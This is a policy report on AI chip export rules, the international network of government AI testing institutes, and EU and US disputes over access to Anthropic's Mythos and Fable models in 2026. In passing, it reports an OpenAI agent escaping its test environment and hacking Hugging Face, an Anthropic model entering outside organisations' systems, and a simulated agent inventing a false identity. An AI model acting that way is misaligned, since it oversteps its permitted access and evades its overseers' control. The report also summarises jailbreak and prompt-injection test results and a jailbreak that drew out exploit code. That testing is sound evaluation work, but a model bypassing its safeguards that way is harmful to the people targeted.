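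The programme offered to sell allies packages of chips, cloud services and models instead of rationing their chips. Poland no longer had a cap, but it had no guaranteed allowance either. Buying a package also ties a country more closely to American suppliers than buying chips alone does. A country that owns its chips can run any model on them, including an open Chinese one, but a country that also buys the cloud service and the models depends on the companies that operate them.

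### The rules for allied buyers at the end of 2026

The replacement, the rule on remote access to chips, took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that it formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights. The worldwide licence requirement, the list of favoured countries, the country caps and the related authorisations are all gone. As written, the new rule treats a Polish or Swiss company buying chips for its own use the same as a German one.

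BIS kept its claim over foreign-made chips worldwide, so a chip from a factory in Taiwan remains under American export law after a European company buys it. The new rule relies on this claim to require licences for data centres that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries. The requirement applies once a supplier knows that a data centre will provide such companies, or their foreign subsidiaries, with more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing (about 760 H100s).

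Operators cannot easily avoid the threshold by splitting work among data centres, because BIS counts data centres that share work over a network as one. The control also applies if a buyer starts serving Chinese customers only after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have ninety days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future exports. A European cloud company with Chinese customers may therefore have to choose between those customers and its supply of American chips.

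BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, wrote the rule and directed its release. Allied officials who want to change it may need to persuade those offices as well as BIS, which is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

Some partners are worse off than before November. The rule extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Buyers there with an American parent company are exempt as long as the supplier reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Thailand more easily than a Thai company can, much as it could have done in Poland under the 2025 rule. Nvidia's customers in those countries no longer face a fixed cap, but BIS has not published an amount up to which it will normally approve sales.

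## The network of government AI testing institutes

Two months before BIS issued the Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries by their access to AI chips, another part of the US Commerce Department launched a group of governments that compare ways of testing AI models. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members include Kenya, Singapore and the whole European Union, although the rule capped chip exports to Kenya, Singapore and some EU countries. Washington was probably able to include them because members mainly share testing methods, which are much less sensitive than chips or model weights.

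### From Bletchley to San Francisco

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the EU signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause serious harm. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test such models, and other countries followed, as TIME reported a year later.

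The UK and US governments agreed a memorandum on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their AI safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. They also intended to share information across all their work, as far as national law and their contracts allowed. Both institutes got access to unreleased models through agreements with the developers, so a company could in principle limit what one institute told the other.

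Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced a wider network at a second summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement and were possible members. But that September, Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed Kenya as the last of the ten initial members, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS. Germany and Italy are represented only through the EU.

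The other founders of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which became its chair. At its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, the network described its members as technical organisations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They planned to work on safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting results, and sharing information with countries that had less expertise.

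The American institute belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The network's launch announcement, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, also introduced a taskforce on AI and national security called TRAINS. Its experts came from the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and other American bodies, and they were to test whether models could help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or with cyberattacks. No ally had a seat, so from the start the United States also had its own forum for the most dangerous subjects.

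### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The day before the network's launch, the American and British institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release test of a model. They tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The institutes ran separate tests, helped each other with methods and interpretation, and showed Anthropic their first findings before the release. The main results below are from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, with the best score of any comparison model in brackets.

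| Area | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Public research questions: mostly well below human experts | Findings not published |
| Hacking | 40 public challenges: solved 32.5% (35%) | 47 challenges, 32 of them private: solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level (29%) |
| Software and AI development | Public tasks in improving AI models: 57% of the best human improvement (48%) | Private tests: completed 66% of software tasks (64%) |
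| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks: mostly worked | Public and private jailbreaks: routinely worked |

The Americans relied on public tests, while the British had built many of their own. Private tests stay useful for longer, but outsiders cannot check them. In biology, the Americans also gave the model software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, and the model outscored human experts on questions about those sequences when using it. It is unclear from the public report whether the Americans saw the British biology findings.

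US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that their results did not show whether the model was safe to release. They had access to it for only a limited period, and they expected users to find better ways to draw out its abilities and bypass its safeguards.

Their second joint report, in December 2024, covered OpenAI's o1. It dealt with biology, hacking and software but not safeguards, because the version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for release. That version also had trouble using software tools, so the testers had to adapt their own programs. Experts from the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency CISA read records of the model's hacking attempts. Again, only the American biology results appeared.

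US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reached different results on o1's hacking ability. On the US institute's 40 public challenges, o1 solved 45 per cent at least once in ten tries, against 35 per cent for the best earlier model, a lead of only four challenges. On the UK institute's apprentice-level challenges, it only matched the best earlier model, at 46 per cent, and on easier ones it did worse, with 79 per cent against 90. Anyone who saw only the US figures would have thought o1 was a clear advance in hacking, which is a good reason for two institutes to test the same model with different questions.

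### Why one model gets several scores

The two institutes and Singapore's had meanwhile tried running the same tests on one model. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, so nobody had to ask a company for early access. They used easy public tests because they wanted to compare procedures.

Singapore's team first scored the model at 89.9 per cent on school maths problems, while the American team scored it at 96.4, although both had put the same eight worked examples in their prompts. The teams swapped code and records of the model's answers to find out why their scores differed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* attributes the gap to how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text it let the model write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, and the British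 score was 94.8.

The gap was larger on a reading test that included some unanswerable questions. The teams measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer the model gives).

| Institute | Worked examples | Model told to reason step by step | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
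| Britain | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| United States | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The Americans had spent extra time refining their instructions. None of the scores is wrong. The British figure is closer to what a casual user would get, while the American figure is closer to what a determined user could get. A government worried about skilled attackers needs a figure like the American one, and it could underrate a model if an ally sent it a figure like the British one without the settings used in the test.

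### Testing in ten languages

The Americans also tested Llama in fourteen languages. It did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the Americans wrote their examples of reasoning in English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. The Network's second exercise addressed this problem. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) dates the results to 10 February 2025 and names nine participants, every Network member except the United States.

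*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with questions about privacy, violent and non-violent crime and intellectual property, and with jailbreak attempts. The institutes translated over 6,000 questions for the tests. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgments.

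On average, people accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Answers in other languages were slightly less safe than those in English, and protection was weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models handled only about half the jailbreak attempts acceptably. Unexpectedly, English did worse than other languages on privacy.

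The AI judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. Most often, the model had opened with a warning and then helped anyway, and the judge had accepted the warning. Translation also caused problems. One question was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

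Vij and colleagues used one run per language and few graders, so small differences between languages mean little. The finding about AI judges is more useful because many testers rely on them.

### Testing agents

The same nine members published a third exercise, on agents, during a July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. Singapore led a part that tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools to prevent real harm. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as obtaining a fake passport. In others the user's request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send money or private data to a stranger.

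*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for one model and 23 per cent for the other, far below those in the earlier exercise on ordinary conversation. Some of the failures were due to incompetence, because an agent also failed if it could not complete a harmless task, which happened in about 30 per cent of such tasks in English. A few agents noticed that they were in a simulation. One invented a false identity, used it to apply for a US social security number, and added a warning to use such simulations responsibly.

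In the other part, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office gave two open models hacking challenges and varied the settings. They allowed each attempt 2.5 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. On the harder set of challenges, one model used up this allowance in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts, but doubling the allowance made almost no difference. The choice of challenges affected success more than any setting did. On 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, the models had run into faults in the test computers, so the scores may understate their abilities.

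Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. Seah and colleagues write that Model E did worse at high temperatures but Model F did not. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, reverses the two models. An ally that relied on the summary to set up its own tests would have adjusted the wrong model.

### What members exchange and what they keep

The institutes share methods most freely. Singapore wrote the grading instructions for both later exercises, Britain contributed a statistical tool for comparing settings, and the institutes published the translated questions from the second exercise online for anyone to use. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise. The Americans missed that exercise, among others, but its hacking tests ran partly on code that CAISI had published.

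Each institute has to get access to models from the developers, not through the Network. The first two joint exercises tested models that anyone could download, and the third added one unnamed closed model. Nothing published about the exercises suggests that they gave Japan or Kenya access to an unreleased American model.

Besides the British biology findings, members have withheld the models' identities from the published scores for the second and third exercises. They named the two models tested in the second, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but not which did worse, so a Kenyan bank choosing between them could not learn which was safer in Swahili. The Network has published no classified findings, and members would need an intelligence channel to share any. Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States have one through the Five Eyes pact, but the Network's other members are outside it.

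### Paris and the new names

On 11 February 2025, the day after the second exercise appeared, Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. About sixty countries signed it, including France, India and China. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security, while Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry.

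Three days later the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and ministers said it would focus on crime and national security threats, not bias or free speech. The American institute became CAISI in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told it to develop guidelines for securing AI systems and to help companies write voluntary standards.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes confirmed a new name for it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became the network's coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*.

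Members presented the name change as a sharper focus. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said it reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. There is a fair case for this, since the members had never regulated anything and their first joint exercise, under the old name, had used school maths. All ten members stayed, and the new name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to remain.

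Others could see the change as a retreat. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI took part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and that it would advocate for US interests. When the Network launched, its members spoke of sharing AI's benefits with countries at all stages of development. The 2025 exercises also tested whether models refuse harmful requests, while the Network's main guidance since the change is about measuring what models can do.

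The evidence of a retreat seems stronger for the United States than for the Network. The Americans had missed two exercises before the Network's name changed, while the other nine members kept testing safeguards and harmful behaviour. The later guidance may also be only a first step, since members say they will focus on agents next.

### The suspended technology deal

Britain and the United States tried to renew their institutes' partnership in September 2025, when they signed the Technology Prosperity Deal during President Trump's state visit. The deal covered AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the institutes would work towards best practice in measuring models, improve understanding of the most advanced ones and exchange staff. The deal imposed no legal obligations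 and would take effect only as the two countries made "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement.

In December 2025 Washington suspended its $40 billion technology deal with Britain. Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) reported that American officials were concerned about British digital regulation and food standards. The British government said the next day that it wanted to resume talks promptly, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025).

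Talks restarted in February 2026, but Kirkwood wrote in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026) that they had only partly resumed by late October. The governments still disagreed about Britain's tax on digital services and its online safety rules.

The institutes kept working together after the suspension. The deal had not changed existing agreements, and by July 2026 the two institutes had written a joint paper on how to analyse test logs. However, a plan to exchange AI testers had become a bargaining chip in a dispute that was partly about food.

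### The 2026 documents

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions about testing. Most of the agreed points follow from the exercises. The Network agreed that testers should decide what they are measuring before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, check transcripts for faults, state how uncertain the results are, consider different languages and cultures, and make their main findings clear to non-specialists.

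The open questions were harder. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them:

- whether a test should start from a theory of how a model could cause real harm
- what testers with little money or time should do first
- what information they should share
- how flexible standard report forms should be
- how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and software around the model

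The question of how much to share matters most to allies. Publishing every detail of a test lets others check the work, but it may also help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, and some offered answers. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for test questions on weapons or hacking and details of jailbreaks. This is sensible advice on what to publish, but institutes could still share such material with one another in confidence, and neither the February list nor the Network's July guidance has rules for that.

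*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside testers who use existing tests with automatic grading. It covers mistakes that the joint exercises had exposed. It recommends that testers check AI judges against human graders on a sample of answers and keep full logs, including the settings. As a starting point, it suggests refining prompts on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and reporting scores only on a separate 20 to 30 per cent, so that the scores don't measure how well the prompts were tuned to particular questions.

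The guidance leaves out attempts to break safeguards, experiments on how much a model helps a person do harm, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It leaves problems specific to testing agents to other documents, though it says many of its practices apply to agents too. An ally would most want help in these areas when judging a new frontier model, but shared details could also help an attacker, and experts agree less on how to do such tests well.

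The United States has had considerable influence over these texts despite missing two exercises. The July guidance builds mainly on a NIST draft, and NIST said that much of the February agreement reflected CAISI's work. Countries that follow the guidance will therefore be using partly American methods, which should at least make their results easier to compare with American ones.

### Britain and Canada

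On 13 October 2026, a few weeks after a White House request temporarily cut AISI off from new American models, Britain and Canada renewed their May 2024 AI partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out plans for the two countries to develop compatible security standards, share more information, and hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, the risks they pose and how to test them.

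Under the provision on information, sensitive reports can go through Five Eyes channels, which the Network lacks. But the United States belongs to Five Eyes, and Britain would still need American consent to pass on anything that came from American intelligence.

The agreement is more tentative about staff exchanges and coordinated tests, which the governments are only "exploring", more than two years after Britain and the United States used similar language about exchanging staff. The governments can share what they learn about American models but cannot promise each other access to the models themselves.

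## The European Union's request for access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview and let only chosen organisations use it, under Project Glasswing. No EU institution was among them, so the European Union had to ask a company, rather than another government, for access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, first got to use a Mythos model in September.

### April and May

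Major American banks and the Pentagon had early access to the model, according to Chandler's *Anthropic Denies EU Access to Claude Mythos, ChatGPT 5.5 Comes to Rescue* (2026). heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that AISI also got to test it. European banks, which were among the most worried, did not have access. Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official who teaches at KU Leuven in Belgium, pointed out that financial systems run on ageing software and are closely connected, so one failure can set off others. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank told banks in May that lack of access was no excuse for waiting.

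The European Commission, the EU's executive, spent weeks asking Anthropic for access. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had held "four or five meetings" with the company by 11 May, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). Anthropic also turned down an invitation to a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, saying it had come at short notice. That month, thirty members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen to ask that ENISA get access.

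Officials at the hearing were calmer than the politicians. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the Commission's AI Office, said its analysis had found significant capabilities in Mythos and that other models would soon have them too. Her staff had no access to Mythos, so they presumably relied on what others had published. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already successfully using weaker models to patch their own flaws. Despina Spanou, another Commission official, wanted less talk of Mythos and more attention to basic security. Six of the 27 member states had still not passed the EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, into national law.

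De Vries had a point, and Europeans also benefit when Apple or Microsoft uses Mythos to fix software used worldwide. But a European bank's lack of access mattered most for the code it wrote for itself, which nobody outside the bank can check.

### OpenAI's offer

On 11 May the Commission welcomed an offer from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to provide access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's latest model for security work. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, had made the offer in writing. It covered the AI Office, European governments and businesses, and included briefings from OpenAI's engineers. Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish companies BBVA and Telefónica were among the first firms to use GPT-5.5.

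The EU would be getting a model about as capable at hacking as Mythos, which Anthropic was withholding. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos 68.6 per cent. GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos, to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. The Commission wanted access so it could monitor how OpenAI deployed the model and address security concerns, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). At that point the Commission still referred to "potential access". ENISA later received a successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

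The public thanks OpenAI received from a regulator were useful because the Commission was considering whether to put ChatGPT under the EU's stricter rules for very large search engines. Chandler suggests that the offer was partly meant to improve relations. The offer also let Osborne say that AI companies shouldn't be "the sole arbiters of cyber safety", which sounded like a criticism of Anthropic, although OpenAI was also choosing who got its model.

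### Why the EU had to wait

Schaefer reported in May that the US government had so far opposed any wider access to Mythos on security grounds. He cited no document or named official, but other facts are consistent with his report. Anthropic had consulted the government about its June expansion of Project Glasswing. When the government let the company bring back Mythos 5 at the end of June, only approved American organisations could use it at first.

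OpenAI's offer is the main problem with this explanation, because Washington apparently let a similarly capable model go to the EU in the same weeks. The administration may have treated the two companies differently. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had called Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

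Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, speculated as an outsider about two other reasons. He thought Anthropic might be trying to reduce the risk of leaks and avoid bureaucracy, and he called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with AISI. The later talks with ENISA, which were largely about secure access, give some support to the worry about leaks. But Anthropic had given the preview to dozens of organisations by then, and it is hard to see why an EU security agency was more likely to leak than all of them.

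The comparison with AISI is better supported. AISI had been testing Anthropic's models before release since 2024. The AI Office began enforcing the AI Act with a team of 36, roughly a third the size of AISI's technical staff. In April, some of its officials thought it was understaffed. These differences would explain why Anthropic chose AISI as a tester ahead of the AI Office. They don't explain the treatment of European banks, which wanted to check their own systems.

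RUSI described companies as wary of the AI Office because it is a regulator, and that wariness may also have played a part. Anything Anthropic showed the office in May could have counted against it once fines became possible in August. Anthropic eventually made its offer to ENISA, which does not police AI developers, and that choice may reflect the same wariness. But OpenAI, which faced the same law, offered its model to the AI Office, and both companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models.

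Of these reasons, only opposition in Washington would have kept out European banks, ministries and regulators alike. AISI's record probably explains why Britain was an exception. Anthropic has said little, and declined to comment even when ENISA finally got a model in September.

### The offer of early June

Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Anthropic told the Commission over the following weekend that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June.

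The two sides still had to agree on terms. A source told Agence Europe that the EU needed a framework guaranteeing secure access, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The EU also worried about how much Anthropic could see of European systems when ENISA used the model on them.

The EU's access was still unsettled when the US order of 12 June forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. An ENISA official had confirmed after the offer of access that the agency did not yet have active access, although some accounts say that the order cut it off. Dragos and Cisco, which had received access earlier, kept the preview version, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

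The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) wrote that month that the EU was "queuing" for access instead of shaping the market, and that the AI Office should be able to test models' hacking skills itself. If the EU had had its own testers, there would have been one less reason to prefer AISI, though this would not have given the EU access to Mythos.

### What the AI Act allows the Commission to demand

In May, Regnier said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed". Those powers come from the EU's AI Act and cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", have extra duties, including testing, reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers against these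 providers since 2 August 2026.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The provider must answer fully and accurately |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with outside experts if it wishes, and demand access to it | Documents are not enough to judge compliance, or the office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The office has found a breach or a serious systemic risk |
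| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3 per cent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to reply |

The fine applies to refusing access as well as to breaking the main rules. Christoph (2026), *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for a refusal, but the European Commission's text of *Article 101* does not include this lower limit. Christoph estimates that 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent.

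In July, the European Commission defined "access" in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can ask for the connection that customers use, as well as source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and everything the company's own employees can access. It can also make the company switch off logging so that the company can't monitor the tests. That would address part of the problem that delayed the June talks, but only for tests under this law.

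The Commission has said it prefers to start with informal technical talks and to use its formal powers if the talks fail. Formal action can be slow. A company has at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings before it is fined, and can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice. In urgent cases, however, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case, if there is initial evidence of a breach.

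The AI Act is poorly suited to what Europeans mostly wanted from Mythos. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model to evaluate it, and the Commission must state its purpose when it asks. The article does not require Anthropic to let ENISA use Mythos to search European networks for flaws, or to let a bank in Frankfurt use it at all.

### Models not on sale in the EU

The Act applies to companies anywhere if they place a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Its reach therefore depends heavily on what counts as placing a model on the market.

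The European Commission reads this broadly. According to its *General FAQ*, it means the first time a model is available in the EU, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. Internal use also counts if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. The law firm Freshfields adds that the company need not charge, as long as it is acting commercially.

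Mythos Preview was probably beyond the EU's legal reach in April and May, because the AI Act's enforcement powers had not begun and Anthropic was offering the model to a closed, mainly American group. A single European company in that group might have brought the model under the Act, but a lawyer could reasonably argue that a private trial does not place a model on the market. Applying the Act to such trials also gives cautious developers a reason to keep European partners out of them.

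Mythos 5 is a different case, because Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the public under the name Fable 5. The Act regulates models, and a version with fewer blocks is arguably the same model, so the AI Office has a good argument that it can demand access to Mythos 5 even if no European customer has it. The Commission has not tested this argument in public. In September it declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

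American law could also block the Commission's access. If Washington forbade access by foreigners, as it did in June, a company that obeyed would have to refuse the Commission, but could argue that it had no lawful choice. The AI Act's provisions on access and fines do not cover this situation.

### What the EU has obtained since

On 1 July, the day after Washington lifted its restrictions, the Commission said that Anthropic's offer had still not "concretely materialized", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Six days later, the Commission published a plan to rely less on such offers. ENISA would help write a European blueprint for getting access to advanced models, and would work with the Commission's research centre to build a secure platform for testing them. The platform is due at the end of 2026, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity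 agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. A separate European capacity to evaluate models is due in 2027.

Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. The US order had been in force for only 18 of the roughly hundred days since Anthropic's offer, but US limits on Mythos 5 outlasted the order. Techzine reports that the two sides also spent months arguing over the nature and scope of the access.

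ENISA may use the model only for defence. It did not get Mythos 5.1, the newest version at the time, but apparently AISI didn't have it either. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which leaves ENISA's September version two releases behind. Neither side has said which safeguards are active in ENISA's copy, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. If some are, the model may refuse tasks it can do, and ENISA's tests would understate the danger.

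ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release on 3 September, a much shorter wait than for Mythos Preview. But OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra widely and had been working with the agency since the spring.

It is unclear whether the new law helped ENISA get access. Access came less than six weeks after the enforcement powers began, but Anthropic had made its offer two months before they began, and Regnier credited "constructive collaboration". The Commission appears not to have made a formal demand under Article 92.

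The AI Office has the power to demand information from model providers and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents over the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient.

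Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act excludes research and development, and a model that breaks out during a test may not yet be on the market. If the companies successfully argued that this exclusion applies, the AI Office would have the least power over a model in the months before release, when AISI does much of its testing by agreement.

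## The June 2026 US order against foreign access to two Anthropic models

The US order that interrupted ENISA's talks with Anthropic reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a script that sent Fable a greeting every minute that evening and got its last reply just before 10 p.m.

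### The letter and its legal basis

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, signed the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order covered, for example, a London bank, a Kenyan ministry and a French student in Boston. Lutnick also threatened the company with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

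Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking people at login would not have been enough, because many businesses have built Claude into software that sends it requests automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that such a tool could put a company in breach if a foreign employee or contractor used it. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8.

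Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of BIS's regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require licences for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Harvard Law Review noted that Lutnick had not explained which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

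BIS had also never treated using a model online as an export. Its view that cloud services fall outside export rules goes back to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS authority over remote access, as a sign that Congress thinks the bureau lacks that authority. The bill is weaker evidence than the bureau's own opinions, because Congress sometimes writes into law a power that an agency already claims.

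Another difficulty is the word "technology", which American export law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick named no such item. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a single answer from a model could count as technology if it helped someone make a controlled product. Harvard Law Review replied that Lutnick had required licences for the models themselves and had not mentioned particular answers.

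Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers and that Fable's answers were informational material, which a separate sanctions law protects from government controls. The department withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

Members of Congress raised similar doubts. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) to ask whether he had consulted other agencies and given public notice, which they understood the 2018 Act to require before the government controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models, including open ones, had the same abilities and remained on sale.

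Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that no interagency review of the order had taken place and that none was needed, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they don't have to approve a letter of this kind. So the State Department, which would have to explain the order to allies, had no formal say in it.

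### The reported jailbreak

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials. Kessler would not confirm this at the hearing. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model, and that the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, did such assessments.

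Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding from the start. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could also find. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to every jailbreak, so recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

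After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. It said every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but outsiders can run the same test on the other models, which makes a false claim risky. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, the body Kessler credited with assessing such risks, agreed that the company's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the changes described below.

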